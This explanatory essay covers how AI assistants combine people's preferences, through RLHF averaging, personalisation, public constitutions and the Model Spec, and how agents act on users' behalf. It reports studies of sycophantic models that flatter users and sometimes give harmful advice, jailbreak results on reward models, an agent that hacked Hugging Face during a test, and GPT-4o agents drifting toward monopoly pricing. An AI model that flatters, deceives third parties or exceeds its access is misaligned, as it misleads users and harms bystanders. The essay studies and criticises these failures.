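Surveys can still help the people who write the rules. Reed and colleagues proposed a mathematical description of how society expects self-driving vehicles to behave. Regulators would draw it up with input from affected communities. The researchers surveyed more than 2,000 people about a self-driving city bus and held two workshops. Most people wanted the bus to protect all road users equally and not to take risks to save time. But workshop participants strongly suggested that the bus should always obey the rules of the road, while survey respondents wanted it to break a rule to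 avoid injuring someone.

Averaging those answers would hide the disagreement. A lawmaker could instead ask the workshop participants whether they were thinking of a bus that speeds to keep to its timetable or one that crosses a line to avoid hitting a child, and then write a different rule for each case.

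## How do AI assistants handle the same choice?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT have no equivalent of a traffic code for most of what people ask them. The companies that make them train them on many people's judgments, adapt them to each user, and also write rules themselves.

An assistant starts out as a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. To make it helpful, companies commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers, and engineers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model is normally given the question and the answers but not who chose between them, so it learns a single scale from everyone's choices combined.

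### Averaging the raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as her income or how she read the instructions. They proved that when raters differ in these ways and compare every pair of answers equally often, standard training ranks the answers by Borda count, which here is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others.

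Nobody has to choose this voting rule, because it follows from the usual formula for a rater's choices:

probability of preferring *a* to *b* = e^score(*a*) / (e^score(*a*) + e^score(*b*))

The scores that best fit the recorded choices make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An answer that won more often overall therefore gets a higher score, regardless of which answers it beat.

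Suppose a man asks an AI assistant whether to tell his sister that her husband has been lying to her. One answer gives clear advice, another sets out both sides, and a third refuses to discuss it. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the clear advice first, the two-sided answer second, and the refusal last. The other 40 rank the two-sided answer first, the refusal second, and the clear advice last.

| Answer | Wins against clear advice | Wins against both sides | Wins against refusal | Average |
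|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear advice | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Both sides | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives the "both sides" answer the highest score, although 60 of the 100 raters preferred clear advice to either alternative. Nobody decided on this compromise, though it may be a sensible one. If the engineers had left the refusal out of the comparisons, clear advice would have won 60 to 40.

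*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that every method of learning from preferences contains some rule for combining people's views, whether or not the engineers think of it as one. The paper adds that an ordinary election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous range of answers and changes as the data come in.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises school students about college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users save a little time, but some of the others may not find out how they could afford college. Other kinds of averaging also reduce a minority's influence, but here the reward model has no record that the minority exists.

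Hidden context can also arise when a dataset combines answers to two different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude. In half of the comparisons, raters had picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the jailbreaks. One trained only on the harmlessness data did so for 3.7%, but was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers. A model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the jailbreaks.

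The proposed remedy was a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, which is wide when the comparisons conflict. In one version, judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method would help less with the Pell Grant, because raters disagree as much about answers that omit the grant as about answers that mention it.

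### How far the average can go wrong

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes RLHF as training an assistant to please a "mythical user", the imaginary person whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. It measures how well this serves real users on average by using distortion, the same measure used for voting rules. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case users get half the average welfare they could have had.

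In their model, each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses less consistently when two answers are close in value. The parameter β sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. When β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. If the values are 0.1 and 0, that falls to 62%.

Applied to the college chatbot, the model shows what comparisons leave out. Say 20% of students value an answer about the grant at 1 and an answer without it at 0. The other 80% value the answer without it at 0.1 and the one about the grant at 0. Then:

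share of choices for the grant = 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50

Each answer wins about half of the comparisons, although the answer about the grant is worth 0.20 on average and the other only 0.08. If the majority's mild preference rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the grant wins 46% of comparisons and the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though mentioning it still does more good. Adding more raters would not help. Someone who cares ten times as much about an answer cannot be ten times as likely to choose it, because the probability of choosing it cannot exceed 100%.

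Gölz and colleagues proved that if each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 when there are many possible answers. For a β of 5, the exact limit is 2.5. RLHF does worse, but its distortion cannot exceed 6.4 if engineers let the assistant move freely towards high-scoring answers.

AI assistants usually don't handle the same choice. Engineers penalise the assistant for straying far from the original language model, and the worst case can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose 97% of users value answer A at 0.2, answer B at 0 and answer C at 1, while the other 3% want only B. Raters nearly always compare A or B with C. A wins 3.2% of its comparisons and B wins 3.6%, so the reward model scores B above A. This does no harm if the assistant can give C. But if the original model hardly ever writes C, the penalty leaves the assistant to choose between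 A and B. It picks B, even though A would win 71% of direct comparisons with B and is worth 0.19 to the average user, compared with 0.03 for B.

So a tiny minority can get its way by accident. An alternative called Nash learning avoids this. It trains the assistant to win, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other assistant that stays equally close to the original model. Gölz and colleagues showed that Nash learning's distortion never exceeds 2.5 under these conditions, with or without the penalty.

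The bounds come from cases the researchers built to make each method fail, so they don't measure how badly real assistants serve people. But an assistant that serves people well on average may still fail some of them, such as the student who needed the grant.

### An assistant for each user

A company could instead find out which student is asking, for example by giving each user her own reward model. Few people will make thousands of comparisons, so designers usually train shared components on everybody's data and learn only a few personal weights from each user, a form of partial pooling. This requires data that record who made each choice. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, links conversations with 21 language models to 1,500 people from 75 countries.

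The other way is memory, which lets the assistant store facts from earlier conversations and read them before it answers, without retraining. An assistant that remembers a student's family income can tell her about the grant without telling everyone else, so the majority's preference doesn't have to decide every user's answer.

A language model can also take on a set of values from fairly little training. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on worked solutions to simple economic games. One version pursued its own interest, while the other also weighed what would happen if everyone acted the same way, a principle from the philosopher Immanuel Kant.

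Lu and colleagues then gave both versions a crash dilemma like those in the Moral Machine. Both approved of the car that saves more lives. When asked about buying one, the self-interested version became less willing if family members would be on board, much like the Americans Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed. The Kantian version gave the same answer whoever the passengers were. The original GPT-4o put other people first even when its imagined family was at risk.

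The researchers chose these values without involving any users. But a company could offer such versions as settings, giving its customers something like the Ethical Knob for every decision they handed over.

### Flattery and reinforced beliefs

An assistant that learns what its user likes may learn that she likes agreement. Researchers call the resulting flattery sycophancy, and it begins before any personalisation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) reviews evidence that raters, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes score well-written agreement higher than a correct answer that contradicts the user.

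Memory can make AI assistants more sycophantic. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested models with and without that history. Models usually agreed with the user more when they had the history, and a stored profile of the user had the largest effect. With the profile, agreement rose by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample is small, and newer models may behave differently.

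Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies more highly and were more willing to use the assistant again.

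That last result is a serious problem for learning from one user. If the assistant learns from her ratings, a version that makes her more stubborn gets higher ratings. An assistant can strengthen a user's habit by praising it, whereas a car that copies a driver's habit of passing closely leaves that habit unchanged.

An assistant can also remember a fact and still give bad advice. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* cites tests of ten leading models in which sycophancy was among the main failures. In some of these failures, the model recommended something that would be harmful given what the user had told it.

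### Personalisation within limits

In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024), Kirk and three colleagues argue for personalising AI assistants within limits that society sets. They expect a personalised assistant to be more useful and to serve people whose tastes and values are lost in an average. They also expect it to collect more private data, make some users dependent on it, and deepen political division by confirming what each person already thinks.

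The proposal has three tiers. The law would set restrictions that nobody can remove, companies could add their own, and users would adjust whatever remained. Applied to a car passing cyclists, the law would set a minimum gap, the carmaker could set a wider default, and the owner could choose to leave still more room. The scheme depends on lawmakers, because where they set no restrictions, the company's tier is the highest.

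Personalisation isn't the only way to respect disagreement. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralism:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It would tell the man why some people would speak to his sister and why others would stay out of it.
- A steerable model answers from a perspective that the user selects, such as that of a particular religion.
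- A distributional model gives each answer as often as a given population would. If 60% of people would tell the sister, so would 60% of its replies.

The Overton form suits advice, because the user can read several views and make up his own mind. The distributional form is useful for predicting a survey but odd for counselling one worried brother, because the advice he got would depend on chance. Steering lets the user choose the perspective, but he could pick one that already agrees with him.

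Sycophancy can undermine all three. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that a model may offer a fair range of views across all its conversations and still lean towards the user's view in each one. Tests that use only neutral questions will miss this, so testers should also pose as users who have already stated an opinion.

### Asking the public

Companies that set limits on an AI can ask people what those limits should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI, which is a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers during training. The organisers chose participants to be roughly representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own.

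The researchers turned statements with broad support into principles. About half of these overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the assistant accessible to people with disabilities. The team then trained one model on each constitution. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. That model was experimental, but Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

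Unlike the Moral Machine's visitors, these people knew they were proposing rules for a machine and could write in an option the organisers had missed. But selecting statements with broad support leaves out the questions that divide people, where a company most needs guidance.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international study. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each looked at 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. OpenAI also had a language model rank the answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of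 pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledged that the ranking program had already learned from data about human preferences, so its rankings could have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the document. Participants also had to read English, and the company chose both the requests and the answers.

Researchers tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a model searched for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher was slower but caught things the model missed, such as how participants would want an assistant to handle an indirect hint of suicide. The company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle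 or practicality. It did not check with participants that the proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI changed the text of the Model Spec but, unlike Anthropic, did not train a separate model on the public's answers. The study therefore cannot show whether the public's views changed how an assistant behaves.

### Who draws the boundary?

The current Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions can't cover every situation. The update organises the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct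 the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

Inside those boundaries, the assistant should learn from its user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a person compares job offers and the model applies a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours. The model has to show her that assumption so she can correct it. Many of the drivers in the Porsche study wanted the same from their car.

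The Spec also limits what the assistant may infer about what a user wants. A user who once called herself a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless she asks for a partisan account. This limit addresses sycophancy directly by stopping the assistant from treating a guess about what she would like to hear as a request.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives another example, in which a user has told ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake. The assistant should ask once, then order the cake if he confirms. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi would let users set firmer limits on themselves. OpenAI holds that a model may help a person reflect but should not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has made.

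Users therefore control a good deal, but they do not set the limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone on the company's staff can propose changes, and that people from several departments approve the final text. The public can comment, but OpenAI warned in its collective alignment study that it was less likely to adopt proposals about rules higher in its hierarchy. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that users cannot change.

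OpenAI wants hard rules mainly against catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law, and leaves most other behaviour to defaults that users can change. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it says, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also argues that greater intelligence cannot settle disagreements about values, so people need a written text that they can criticise. Its reason for not simply following the survey is that participants judged single answers without considering what might happen if millions of people received them, such as mass political persuasion.

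These are good reasons for having few hard rules and publishing them, but weaker reasons for letting a company write them alone. Deciding which harms deserve a hard rule is a moral judgment, and one of the Spec's three stated goals, maintaining OpenAI's "license to operate", serves the company's own interest.

Anthropic also writes its own limits, but the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 relies mostly on judgment and character, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. Anthropic argues that rules can't cover every case, and that training a model on narrow rules may teach it the wrong general lesson. It keeps fixed prohibitions where a mistake would be so harmful that predictability matters more than flexibility. It also gives human oversight priority over the model's ethical judgment, because training might instil bad values without anyone noticing. The commentator thezvi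 thinks the October update made Anthropic's approach differ more from that of OpenAI, whose Spec remains a set of rules for action.

The difference may matter less to a user than the fact that in both cases employees of a private company decide what she cannot change. Fourteen appointed people shaped Germany's rules for driverless cars, but an elected parliament then decided which rules to make law. An assistant's users, by contrast, can only complain or switch to another company.

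Models can also fail to follow a written boundary. OpenAI said in October that its current models did not yet fully follow the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### When the assistant acts for its user

If an assistant only gives advice, the user can ignore it. But an agent, an assistant that can act on its own, may buy things, book trips and send messages. Other people affected by these actions did not choose the assistant or its settings, so they are in the same position as the cyclist.

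Some of the Spec's examples protect third parties. In one that Clubic describes, a user tells ChatGPT to use any means to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The assistant may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another example, a user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking. The assistant can take this into account when planning his birthday and suggest ramen and mini-golf, but the invitation must not mention that he stopped drinking.

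Other rules mainly protect the user. An agent booking a business trip to London must first agree on a budget and a deadline, then stay within them. An agent allowed to pay a supplier's regular bills must stop if the bank details change, which is a common sign of fraud.

thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Hardly anyone would defend the invented funeral. Suppose instead that an agent is buying a used bicycle from a man who has mentioned that his rent is due tomorrow. It could truthfully offer half the asking price and then wait. The user's past choices might favour doing so, and no law forbids it. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests, which rules out lying to the seller but doesn't settle how hard to press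 him.

The October update also moved OpenAI's rule about controlling side effects from the level that only the company can change to one that a user can override with an explicit instruction. thezvi regrets this, though it may make little practical difference, since the hard rules against serious harm remain. The level matters a great deal to a bystander, because a protection that the user can switch off depends on the user's goodwill, as the cyclist's safety would under the Ethical Knob.

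Small advantages add up for agents as they do for cars. Lu and colleagues had their agents set prices for two competing firms over many rounds. When the instructions gently encouraged the firms to cooperate, all the agents charged more than the competitive price. The original GPT-4o charged the most, close to what a monopolist would, and the Kantian version charged the least. When the instructions stressed competition, the original GPT-4o still charged slightly more than the competitive price, the self-interested version matched it, and the Kantian version went below it.

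GPT-4o had put other people first in the crash dilemmas, but it did not show the same generosity to customers in a market. Raters who compare answers in a conversation are unlikely to notice this, because no single price looks outrageous. A user whose shop earned more would have no reason to correct it, and the customers would not know whom to complain to.

Sometimes the harm to outsiders is far more direct. CNA notes that the new Spec followed criticism of OpenAI over an agent that, during a test, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack would be unacceptable to Hugging Face no matter what the user preferred or what raters preferred on average.

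In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says it aims to maximise human empowerment and preserve individual agency. An agent that gives one person more power over another cannot serve that aim for both of them. Companies could learn more about how much power an agent should give its user over others by asking people to imagine receiving an agent's message or selling to an agent, as well as using one. In crash dilemmas, people's answers depended strongly on whether they imagined themselves in the car or on the road, and the same may be true of dilemmas about AI agents.
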